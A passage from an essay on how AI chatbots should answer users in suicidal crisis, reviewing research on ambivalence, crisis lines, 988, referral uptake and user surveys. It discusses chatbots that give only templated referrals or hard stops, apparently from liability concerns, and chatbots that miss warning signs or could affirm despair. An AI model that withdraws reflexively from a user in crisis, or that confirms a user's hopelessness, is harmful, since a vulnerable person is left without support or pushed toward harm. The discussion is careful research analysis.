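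The ambivalence model that Teismann and colleagues proposed in 2024 tries to explain how a person can attempt suicide while still ambivalent about dying. It has three phases. In the uncertainty phase, which may last minutes or years, the person weighs living against dying. A decision to die begins the transition phase, which is usually short, and the action phase is the attempt. People can decide to die without resolving their ambivalence. Some seem to push it aside, becoming detached and fixed on death, and a chance interruption such as a ringing phone can bring their reasons to live back to mind.

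What a helper should say depends on the person's phase. Someone in the uncertainty phase can discuss both sides of their ambivalence, but someone in the transition phase may first need a little human contact and a reason to step back, and only later a gentle question about their doubts. A chatbot has only the person's words, so it can't see signs like a fixed stare and may not know which phase the person is in.

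The model was proposed as provisional, and it doesn't fit everyone. *The meaning of being suicidal*, an interview study from August 2026, describes some people moving toward death almost automatically, with little deliberation. It warns against taking a chaotic state as a sign of weak intent. If a chatbot looks for ambivalence and finds none, it should not conclude that it asked badly or that the person can't be serious.

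### What happens to people who are stopped or survive

Suicidal people often do not return to the same decision, so getting someone through one crisis can have a lasting effect. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had restrained from a suicide attempt. After about 26 years, around 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The remaining 6% includes accidents and other violent deaths, so at most about 6% were known to have died by suicide.

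Reviews of people treated after self-harm also found that most did not die by suicide in the years that followed. Owens, Horrocks and House pooled 90 studies in 2002 and found that about 2% of patients died by suicide within a year and about 7% after more than nine years. In 2014, Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell reviewed 177 papers and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within one year and 3.9% within five. Both reviews include people who harmed themselves without wanting to die, so the figures for suicide attempts alone may be higher.

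These percentages are small, but they represent a high risk. *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters* reports a Swiss suicide rate of 12 per 100,000 people in 2018. A one-year figure of 1.6% equals 1,600 per 100,000, more than a hundred times that rate.

Follow-up studies that begin with survivors also leave out everyone who died at the first attempt. A 2016 study by Bostwick and colleagues included those deaths by tracking 1,490 people in Minnesota whose first attempt had come to medical attention. Over 3 to 25 years, 81 of them died by suicide, 48 of them at the first attempt. Of the 33 who died by suicide later, 27 did so within a year. The months after a crisis are therefore dangerous, even though most people survive them.

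These studies establish that stopping an attempt usually does more than postpone a suicide, but they don't show that the people who died would have had the same prospects if someone had reached them. People whom a passer-by can restrain have often hesitated long enough for someone to notice, so they may have been more ambivalent than others. Many also received treatment afterwards, so we can't assume they survived only because the crisis passed. Nobody has done a comparable follow-up of people who told a chatbot they wanted to die and then made no attempt.

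People who survive a suicide attempt are not always glad they did. Of 393 patients asked after an attempt, 36% were glad to have survived, 43% were ambivalent and 21% were disappointed, according to Teismann's slides. A chatbot therefore has no grounds for promising someone that they will be glad to be alive tomorrow.

### Forecasting and coping

People in a crisis often say they know how they will feel. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) checked such forecasts using 94 of the volunteers from the six-week phone study. Each night, the volunteers rated that day's suicidal thoughts from 0 to 10 and predicted the next day's rating.

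| Next day's | Forecast too high | Forecast exactly right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal desire | 37.3% | 35.4% | 27.3% |
| Suicidal intent | 27.7% | 57.1% | 15.2% |

The paper reports that, on average, people expected to be slightly more suicidal than they turned out to be. The direction of this error is unclear, because the paper defines error as experienced minus predicted severity but labels positive errors as overestimates, when by that definition they would be underestimates. The average error was small either way. Suicidal intent may look easier to forecast partly because people who rarely have any can correctly predict 0.

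The study therefore gives little support to the idea that suicidal people badly misjudge the next day. It did not collect predictions made at the worst point of a crisis or predictions about the next hour. It also did not test the much broader prediction that things will never improve, which people are more likely to express to a chatbot.

Suicidal thoughts can also be a way of coping, which helps explain why some people return to them. In *Suicidal Thinking as Affect Regulation*, Coppersmith, Millgram and colleagues (2023) found that 45.7% of 105 volunteers agreed that they thought about suicide to help themselves cope, and 40% said they took comfort from these thoughts. On 77.7% of the days when they had suicidal thoughts, they said the thoughts had helped them with difficult emotions at least a little.

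It is less clear whether suicidal thoughts actually bring relief. Distress fell more between surveys when people had been having suicidal thoughts than when they had not, even when the researchers looked only at times of high distress. But in a model that tested whether suicidal thinking and distress each predicted the other, more severe suicidal thinking predicted more distress four hours later. Coppersmith and his co-authors suggest that any relief may last only minutes. People who took more comfort from suicidal thoughts at the start also had more severe suicidal thoughts over the next six weeks.

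For some users, then, "I keep thinking about it" partly describes how they have been getting through the evening. A chatbot that reacts only with alarm may miss this. The chatbot could also ask what the thoughts do for them and what else has brought some relief, without endorsing suicidal thinking as a way to cope.

### What a reply should do

This ambivalence suggests asking about both the wish to die and the wish to live. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* recommends that clinicians ask patients to rate their current wish to die from 1 to 10, discuss the reasons, and then do the same for the wish to live. If the user in the invented exchange rates their wish to die at 8, it matters a great deal whether their wish to live is a 6 or a 1, and whether it has changed half an hour later. Some of the clinical wording doesn't suit a chatbot, though. One suggested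 question is why patients believe they need to kill themselves. A chatbot could instead ask, "What has made tonight so much worse?", which addresses the pain without assuming that need.

The reasons for living should be the user's own. In Teismann's slides, the most common are family, friends and responsibilities (67%), followed by plans for the future (58%). This user has already mentioned a sister, so the chatbot can ask what comes to mind when they think of her. Telling them how devastated she would be is riskier, because many suicidal people believe they are a burden. As Ventham and Coninx point out in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, someone who believes this may be drawn toward suicide by thinking about what would be best for others.

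Arguing has a similar problem, because if the chatbot makes the whole case for living, the user is left to defend the case for dying. Motivational interviewing, a counseling style in which people voice their own reasons for change, is meant to avoid this. Teismann and colleagues recommend it for suicidal ambivalence and say the helper should acknowledge the reasons for dying with empathy and make the reasons for living emotionally vivid.

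A chatbot can acknowledge those reasons without agreeing with them. Suppose the user writes that they are exhausted, that nothing will ever change and that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot could validate the exhaustion by replying, "You've been fighting this for months, and tonight it's worse than ever. I can see why you're worn out." The user knows how tired they are, so the chatbot can accept that. The other two claims are a prediction about the future and a guess about what other people feel. If the chatbot agreed with either, an apparently neutral source would be confirming the user's despair. Flatly promising that everything will get better isn't much of an improvement, since the chatbot doesn't know that either. It can say that it doesn't see the future as fixed, and ask whether there has been a time when things felt even slightly different.

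There is little direct evidence that any of this prevents suicide, and the studies behind it mostly involve clinicians. Teismann and colleagues also note that the inner debate over whether to live is exhausting and can feed rumination and sleeplessness, so a chatbot that kept asking for pros and cons late into the night could make things worse. Once the user has found a reason to get through the night, it is probably better to turn to what they will do next and who can be with them.

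### When the wish to die seems settled

Someone who has wanted to die for years may find this approach patronizing, because they have told the chatbot what they want and it responds by looking for a part of them that wants to live. They may think a considered wish to die deserves the same respect as any other serious decision about their own life.

Philosophers disagree about whether ambivalence weakens that claim. Harry Frankfurt thought that a divided will was a kind of illness, because a person who wants two incompatible things can't fully endorse either. His view would make it easier to justify overriding an ambivalent person. Ventham and Coninx reject Frankfurt's view. They argue that someone torn between a job abroad and a family at home may simply be responding well to good reasons on both sides, and that being torn about suicide doesn't by itself show that a person has lost the ability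 to decide. They still think that encouraging ambivalence can save the life of someone who has become certain about suicide.

In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Michael Cholbi makes a more practical argument. He accepts that acting for a person's good without their consent can be justified in principle, but only if the person is likely to attempt suicide, the measure works better than any they would agree to, and it makes their life better overall. Cholbi thinks many interventions fail at least one of these tests. The great majority of people who show warning signs do not attempt suicide, and people who are forced into hospital can lose work and relationships and be left traumatized.

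The usual reply to the autonomy objection is that suicidal wishes are unstable. Desire and intent can change within hours, many people who attempt suicide are ambivalent while doing so, and most survivors don't later die by suicide. So a wish stated at the worst point of a night is weak evidence of what the person wants in general. *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness* adds that a surge of deep sadness can make a person disregard their own fundamental desires. Waiting until morning also changes little even if the wish is settled, whereas acting on a wish that isn't settled can't be undone.

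This reply is strong for acute states but weaker elsewhere, since some wishes to die last for years. *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* describes how doctors in Belgium, where the law allows euthanasia for psychiatric suffering, try to distinguish impulsive and chronic suicidality from what they call a rational death wish, a category that remains controversial. A wish to live that comes and goes is also no more obviously the person's true wish than the wish to die. The fact that one mistake would do more harm than the other is a clearer reason to wait a night than to interfere for years.

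A chatbot can't tell from a few messages which kind of wish a person has, and even doctors with far more information struggle to. But it doesn't override the person's will by asking about their reasons or declining to agree that they should die, since they can disagree or close the window. The objection is strongest against steps the user hasn't agreed to, such as alerting someone else without fresh consent, and Cholbi's three tests are much harder to pass for those steps.

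## The case for referring the person to a crisis line at once

The simplest of the four positions is that a chatbot should give a crisis line's number as soon as someone says they are thinking of killing themselves, and then do little else. Its supporters need only believe that a trained person is better to talk to for the next hour than a language model, and that each further exchange with the model delays the call.

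A user who writes at one in the morning shows why some people might favor an immediate referral. The chatbot can't hear the user's voice, and it doesn't know whether they are alone or already in danger. If they stop replying, it can't tell whether they have fallen asleep or need an ambulance, and it can't send help.

An AI model also isn't accountable for its mistakes the way a professional is. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal limits on when and how they must act. No AI has taken on anything equivalent. Many crisis counselors are volunteers, but they at least work for a service that exists to handle these conversations.

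The argument is stronger for widely used chatbots. If a chatbot has a million such conversations a week and handles 99% of them well, it still handles 10,000 badly. A short reply with a phone number leaves much less room for error than an hour of improvised counseling.

### The view that chatbots should not do this at all

Some critics think chatbots should not provide mental health support to teenagers at all. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk of this use "unacceptable". Common Sense Media's researchers and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis. They used both single messages and long conversations in which the symptoms emerged gradually.

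Common Sense Media found that chatbots usually gave suitable replies to clear, single messages. In longer conversations, they missed warning signs, followed side details and kept giving general advice when they should have urgently directed the teenager to professional help. Common Sense Media also objected to features that keep a teenager talking, such as ending every reply with a question, and argued that chatbots should quickly hand the teenager over to human care. It worried that teenagers who get good homework help from a chatbot will trust it just as much about their mental health. In the accompanying press release, Common Sense Media (2025) called on companies to fix these problems or disable mental health support for teenagers.

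This is good evidence against relying on those chatbots for mental health support in general. It is weaker evidence about an openly stated suicidal crisis, because the testers found that replies to explicit messages about suicide and self-harm had improved significantly. The testers did not measure what happened to real teenagers, whether those teenagers followed advice to seek help, or whether crisis lines helped them. The test covered only models available in autumn 2025. In the organization's 2026 test, described earlier, Claude kept to its crisis response under pressure.

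The difference between short and long conversations supports an early referral. If a model is most reliable in its first reply to a clear disclosure, that is a good time to bring in a human. A later report, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, also supports bringing in a human. It found that purpose-built therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, but that apps involving licensed professionals were safer.

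A fifteen-year-old could still type that they want to die to a chatbot with emotional support disabled. The chatbot would have to reply, and even a refusal is a response to the crisis. At that moment, the stricter and milder views both imply that the chatbot should get the teenager to a person quickly.

### Whether crisis lines help

A fast referral is worth making only if the crisis line helps. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. Overall, the findings favored crisis lines, especially for how callers felt during the call and shortly afterwards. But only two were randomized trials, and the reviewers rated 80% of the evidence at high risk of bias.

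Neither trial compared people who called with similar people who did not. In the stronger one, Gould and colleagues introduced a training course for counselors at US crisis centers in stages, using the centers still waiting as the control group. Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a counselor who had taken the course had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call, and 1.35 times the odds of becoming more hopeful. These counselors were also more likely to explore reasons for living and ambivalence about dying. So a counselor's skill makes a difference, which is hard to explain if calls do nothing, but the trial can't show how the callers would have fared without calling. The other trial studied relatives and friends of suicidal men, and Hoffberg and colleagues doubted its results because of errors in how the researchers ran and reported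 it.

Gould and colleagues' other studies in the review have no control group. A study of 1,617 callers by Kalafat and colleagues also has none. The callers' distress and hopelessness fell during the call and had fallen further about two weeks later, but only half of the callers took part in the follow-up. Of those who did, 11.7% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

Without a control group, researchers can't easily tell whether a caller improved because of the call or because the crisis ended naturally. If severe suicidal desire lasts 1.42 hours on average, as in the dense estimate from Coppersmith and colleagues, about 30% of severe states would end within any given half hour. With the sparse estimate of 9.5 hours, only about 5% would. People may also call when they feel worst, so some of them would have improved anyway.

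In the one study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, older people in Hong Kong who had used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. The most likely explanation is that helplines attract people who are already at high risk, so the finding is not good evidence that helplines cause harm.

The quality of crisis lines also varies. When Mishara and colleagues had monitors listen to 1,431 US calls in 2003 and 2004, helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in about half, and 15.6% of the calls fell below minimum standards. A 2014 study of ten Californian hotlines found that counselors in the national network, which has since become 988, asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other hotlines. A chatbot should therefore choose carefully which service it names.

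Someone who is already typing may prefer a text or chat line to a call, but Hoffberg and colleagues found no studies of text lines and only three that covered chat. One simulated costs. In another, raters reviewed 526 chats from 2013 and judged that 20.2% of users felt better by the end and 33.1% did not seem to. The raters could compare ambivalence at the start and end of only 189 chats, and it improved in 18, worsened in 15 and stayed the same in the rest. That study had no control group either, so it doesn't show that chat fails, but it gives much less reason for confidence than the studies of calls do.

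More recent research on phone lines is consistent with the older findings. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, covers nine studies of lines in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. In all nine, suicidal distress fell after a call.

### What 988 has done

The United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 in July 2022 and spent about $1.5 billion on the change, much of it on more staff and capacity. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), the line has since received more than 23 million contacts. Researchers at the federal agency that runs it interviewed 437 adults who had used it. About 98% said it had helped, and 88% said the call had stopped them from engaging in suicidal behavior. However, the study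 had no comparison group, and people who were unhappy with their call may have been less willing to be interviewed.

In April 2026, Vishal Patel and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* estimating 988's effect on deaths. They used death certificates from 1999 to 2022 to project how many people would have died by suicide if the line had not launched (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). Between July 2022 and December 2024, 4,372 (11%) fewer people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide than projected.

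The control is a forecast, so the result depends on the forecast's accuracy. Patel's team ran several checks. The result held when they left out the pandemic years, and they saw no similar fall in England, which had not introduced a comparable line.

Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that deaths fell by 18.2% in the ten states where calls had grown most and by 10.6% in the ten where they had grown least. This difference supports an effect of 988. But the second group's reduction was more than half as large as the first's, even though its calls grew by only 23.6%, compared with 146.2%. If the state and national percentages are on the same basis, the 30 states in between must have averaged a reduction of less than 10.6%, because the national figure is only 11%, so deaths did not fall steadily as calls rose.

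Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states that promote 988 may also be doing more to prevent suicide in other ways. The effect also looked slight when Patel's team examined all ages together, and stood out only when they split the data by age. A result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be chance. But young adults use the line most, so one would expect to see an effect among them.

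988 has probably saved lives, but the 4,372 figure should not be read as a count of them. It is also an estimate of the combined effect of publicity, staffing and a shorter phone number, whereas a chatbot's referral can help only if the person acts on it.

### How many people act on a referral

Giving the number can help users who don't know about the crisis line. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026), a June poll for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, found that 74% of American adults had at least heard of 988. But the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Mental Health Crisis Support and Older Adults* (2026) found that 69% of people aged 50 and over had not heard of it before the survey. Even fewer people know the line well. NORC's *After 3 years 988 suicide crisis lifeline still largely unknown* (2025) found that only 10% of adults were very or extremely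 familiar with it.

Other users will know about the line and have chosen the chatbot anyway. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. Those who had thought about killing themselves in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health. Ueda-Ballmer says in the Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* that young adults were far more likely to name AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

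The best test of what people do after an automated referral is *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. They ran the trial in 2017 on Koko, then an anonymous app where people posted about their troubles and other users replied. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Machine learning classifiers, helped by human moderators in uncertain cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. About two-thirds of them agreed that they were in one, and suicidal thoughts were the most common concern.

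All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then carried on using the app. The 775 in the treatment group first answered a question about how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The rest of the treatment group got a menu of common reasons for not making contact, each leading to a short message that took the concern seriously and corrected any misunderstanding. For example, someone who feared a police visit could learn that this happened in less than 1% of cases.

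Five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

| | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 775 | 805 |
| Used a crisis service, among the 652 who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Used a crisis service, counting everyone who did not answer as a "no" | 20.5% | 16.1% |

Among those who answered, the treatment group was 23% more likely to have used a service, with a plausible range of 3% to 46%. That is one extra person using a service for every 11 who were offered the message, or one for every 23 if no one who didn't answer had used a service. In the control group, which received a bare list, somewhere between one in six and two in five people used a service, unless those who didn't answer were unusually likely to seek help.

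There are several reasons to treat these figures with care. Nobody checked whether people had made contact. Among people who had told the app that they were not in crisis at all, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had denied a real crisis, but others may have exaggerated their use of services. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up. Morris also co-founded Koko.

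The trial also can't show which part of the treatment worked. Being asked "how likely are you?" may by itself have prompted some people to contact a service. The typical follow-up answer came more than 11 hours after the person saw the list, so many of the acute crises had probably ended by then, and the researchers didn't ask when people had made contact. They measured service use, not suicidal thoughts or attempts, so a benefit to safety remains an assumption.

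Among people who named the service they had used, over three times as many mentioned a text line as a suicide hotline, which suggests that a chatbot's referral should include a text line. Of the people who had said they were not likely to use a service, 43.3% later said they had used one, so a user who turns down a crisis line may still contact it later.

The trial supports referring people immediately, but it also supports doing more than that. A question and a few sentences about the user's worry seem to have raised uptake. Everyone saw the crisis services first, so nobody had to wait for help.

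Crisis counselors also find it hard to get people to take the next step. In one of Gould and colleagues' studies, 41.9% of 654 callers followed through when the line referred them to health care. The rate was 59.6% among those with health insurance and 35.6% among those without. More than 70% of veterans who called their own crisis line were seen in person within a week, but that line can refer them to a health system that already serves them. These referrals were for later treatment, so the percentages are better evidence of the obstacles people face than of how many would call a crisis line right away.

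### Why people decline

Of the people offered the menu on Koko, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat", the most common reason. 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% thought their thoughts were too intense, and 19.7% did not trust professionals. The researchers deliberately left out one reason, that the person isn't really in danger and can cope alone. An app cannot know whether that is true, and contradicting someone who says so might put them off getting help.

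Polls of the general public show a similar mix of fears, though the percentages depend heavily on how the pollster asks. NAMI/Ipsos asked adults of all ages how concerned they would be about each of several possibilities, while the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging asked people aged 50 and over what concerns they had.

| Concern about contacting a crisis line | NAMI/Ipsos, all adults | Michigan, aged 50 and over |
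|---|---|---|
| Cost | 54% | 12% |
| Police involvement | 52% | 14% |
| It would not help, or staff could not handle the problem | 50% | 13% |
| Loss of privacy | 49% | 26% |
| Going to hospital | 48% (forced to go) | 15% |
| Waiting to reach a person | Not listed | 8% |

Some of these worries have factual answers. 988 is free, callers don't have to give their name, and in March 2026 they waited an average of 35 seconds. Waiting doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for phone calls, although 17% of NAMI/Ipsos poll respondents who had experience with 988 said it was hard to reach someone without a long wait.

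The fear of police or a forced hospital stay has some basis, so it needs a more careful answer. The line sends emergency services without consent only when a counselor believes that the caller is about to harm themselves and the caller can't or won't work on a safety plan. This is rare across all calls, but in a study of 491 callers whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk, Gould and colleagues found that about a quarter of the calls ended with emergency services sent without the caller's cooperation. The fear is therefore most realistic for the people with the most reason to call. A chatbot can truthfully say that most callers never have anyone sent to them and that counselors try to agree on a plan first, but it should not promise that nobody will come.

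In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 69% of LGBTQ+ respondents were concerned that police might come, compared with 49% of others. The US government closed 988's specialized service for LGBTQ+ young people in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 the health secretary said work to restore it was under way, according to Shastri.

A bad experience with a crisis line is harder to answer with facts. Of the 189 people in the NAMI/Ipsos poll who had been through a crisis that involved 988, their own or someone else's, 75% said the person in crisis got the help they needed and 10% said they did not. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that 71% of the call centers that answered a federal survey had staffing problems, so some calls will go badly. If a user says the line didn't help last time, repeating its number is unlikely to persuade them. The chatbot could suggest a text line or a different service, or ask whether they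 would rather talk to someone they know, which would still involve a human. In the Michigan poll, 83% of older adults said they would be likely to contact a friend or relative in a crisis, compared with 56% for a crisis line.

### Liability and the law

Critics suspect that referrals sometimes protect the company more than the user. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some chatbots offer only a standard referral because their makers fear lawsuits. They write that a teenager describing their distress for the first time may take a templated reply as a rejection and not try again. They want chatbots to behave like trained community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders, who ask about the danger, offer support and help the person find a next step.

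This harm is plausible, but Kaveladze and colleagues do not measure it. Nearly three-quarters of the people who answered the follow-up on Koko rated the bot's help as good, and ratings did not differ significantly between those who received only the list and those who also received the extra message. But people who felt rejected may not have answered. Companies can also have an interest in either side of this argument. Several of the paper's authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines.

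The law already requires some chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that it may cover some general-purpose products. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service.

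Neither law requires the chatbot to end the conversation, so a company can comply and still let the user keep talking. But from July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report annually on their measures to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions, and a cautious company could read that as a reason to have its chatbot say as little as possible. The reports must include how many crisis referrals the operator issued, but need not include how many users contacted a crisis service.

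## The case for staying in the conversation until a human is reached

A user who ignores a referral is still typing to the chatbot. Supporters of the second position agree that someone in a suicidal crisis needs another person, and they would usually have the chatbot give a crisis line's number. But a chatbot that gives the number and then withdraws may end the only contact the user has that night. Supporters want the chatbot to keep talking and keep steering the user toward other people until someone has answered.

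Ursula Whiteside is a psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now and has had suicidal thoughts herself. She told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges. She thinks a chatbot in an acute crisis should try to get the person through the next ten minutes. It would offer to connect them with 988 and keep helping while they are on the line. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should direct them to other people.

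A hard stop can feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that participants often experienced refusals, however gently worded, as a break in a relationship they had come to rely on, and one described feeling shame. A commenter on Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) had talked to their wife until she left, then to relatives until they began calling the police, and finally to Gemini, which offered only a hotline.

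Supporters also say that the chatbot may be the only help available late at night. This argument applies to people who won't call a crisis line, at least not yet, because 988 answers at any hour, while most friends and therapists are asleep at one in the morning.

### Why people turned to a chatbot in a crisis

The most detailed evidence about such people comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited 53 American adults through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and asked them to write about the most memorable time they had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis. About 70% were 35 or younger, two-thirds were women, and a third had household incomes below $30,000. Most had used ChatGPT. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, of whom six were clinicians and ten were advocates for groups such as young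 people and rural communities.

Of the respondents, 33% chose AI over a person because they feared judgment, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. No professional or friend was available to 32% at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. For 40%, the crisis had begun with another person, often someone they would normally have turned to. One respondent was having problems with their boyfriend, who was their only support.

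The users mostly wanted to be heard. Forty-four percent used the chatbot to vent, and several valued that it did not judge them. Nineteen percent asked for advice, sometimes on how to word a difficult message. Nearly four in five users were satisfied with the conversation.

| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
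| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

Ajmani and colleagues add up the first three rows and report that 60% took a positive action. But only 38% moved toward another person, which is the better measure of whether the chatbot helped people reach someone. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have sought help without the chatbot. The respondents had all chosen to use AI in a crisis, and they described the conversations from memory.

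The zero for helplines probably reflects who answered this survey as much as the effect of referrals. Over half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and in the Koko trial some people who saw a list of services said they had used one. The zero is still striking, because chatbots had repeatedly recommended helplines to some respondents. One became frustrated at being told to call and eventually went to sleep.

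A bigger problem is that only four of the 53 described active suicidal ideation. The rest wrote about crises such as grief, a family fight or worsening depression. These accounts help explain why people in distress choose a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of what someone in an acute suicidal state will do after talking to one.

Ajmani and colleagues interpret the accounts using the stages of change model from research on health behavior. On this view, someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis is already contemplating getting help, and possibly suicide too, but isn't yet prepared to act. A referral often fails because it skips the preparation. They conclude that a responsible response makes the person more prepared to take a positive action and de-escalates any harmful one. They call this a "bridge conversation", in which the chatbot helps the user pick one person to contact and work out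 what to say. They acknowledge that it may not be suitable when someone needs emergency help immediately.

Kaveladze and colleagues make the same case more bluntly and call avoidant design unacceptable. Their paper shouldn't count as independent support, since all ten people who wrote the survey paper also worked on it. But it adds a rule that the survey paper lacks, that the chatbot should recommend emergency care when the danger calls for it, even if the user objects.

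A later survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), included many more people who had been suicidal. It covered 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for choosing AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

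Many of these users, then, had someone to tell but were trying to protect that person. A crisis number addresses this worry only by offering a stranger instead. The survey also suggests that pointing users to someone they know may work better. Participants who said the chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. The first result is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has already mentioned one.

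### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

In *Chatbots and Suicide*, the social worker Stacey Freedenthal collects accounts from people who credit ChatGPT with saving their lives. One woman, whose partner had died by suicide, valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another had decided to end her life and told only ChatGPT. It answered each of her reasons for dying, drawing on what she had said in earlier conversations.

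The second account seems to conflict with the advice to let people voice their own reasons for living. Perhaps being known in detail mattered more to her than the technique. One story isn't enough to tell, and testimonials tend to overrepresent successes because people who died can't write them. Freedenthal acknowledges that anecdotes don't generalize, but also cites a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. That figure depends on participants' own judgment of what they would otherwise have done.

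Freedenthal would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided that developers can train it not to enable or encourage suicide.

### How the conversation would go

None of these writers sets out a complete script, but their proposals are compatible. When the user in the invented exchange says that tonight is far worse than usual, a chatbot following these proposals would acknowledge this, then ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves and whether they might act on it tonight. If they have already hurt themselves or are about to, it would direct them to emergency services immediately. Otherwise it would give the crisis line's number and listen for a few messages, long enough to learn what has made tonight so bad.

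Then the chatbot looks for one person the user could reach. The user has mentioned a sister, but Varadarajan and colleagues warn that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe, so it asks whether she would be a good person to talk to tonight. If the user replies that the sister has work in the morning and enough problems of her own, the chatbot could ask what she would want if she knew. It could also mention that people tend to underestimate how willing others are to help. Experiments cited by Varadarajan and colleagues found this, though not among people in a suicidal crisis, and the chatbot can't promise how the sister will react.

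If the user agrees, the chatbot helps write the message. From something like "I'm having suicidal thoughts tonight and I don't want to be alone. Can you call me?" the sister would know what is happening and what to do. "Are you awake?" is easier to send but easy to ignore. For users who would rather call a crisis line, Kaveladze and colleagues suggest practicing the call first.

The chatbot stays while the user waits for a reply. The sister may well be asleep, and someone who already feels like a burden could take her silence as proof of it. It would be sensible for the chatbot to say this before the user messages her and to agree with the user on whom to try next, including the crisis line, which doesn't depend on anyone waking up. Once someone has answered and is with the user, in person or on the phone, the chatbot can step back.

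Staying in the conversation until the user reaches someone is weaker than a warm handoff between two people, because the chatbot knows only what the user types. A user who wants to end the conversation could falsely say that their sister has called.

Users seem to want something close to this order, at least when researchers ask them outside a crisis. Participants in the 2026 survey ranked six possible replies to a suicidal disclosure, and an acknowledgment followed by standard crisis resources came first. They were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

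The preference for resources or a handoff over further conversation was strongest among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, and it almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of high risk. Supporters of staying can argue that pushing people at high risk toward a handoff will drive them away. But their reluctance to accept help may also be part of the crisis. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be least willing to seek help. Their preferences are good evidence of what help they will accept, but don't show whether it will keep them safe.

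### Dependence and agreement with despair

The main danger in staying is that the chatbot may replace human support instead of leading the person to it. Talking to it brings some relief, so telling a friend feels less necessary, and the user never finds out whether the friend would have minded. Among the 202 people in the survey, 16.3% said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced support from other people or whether that support was already missing.

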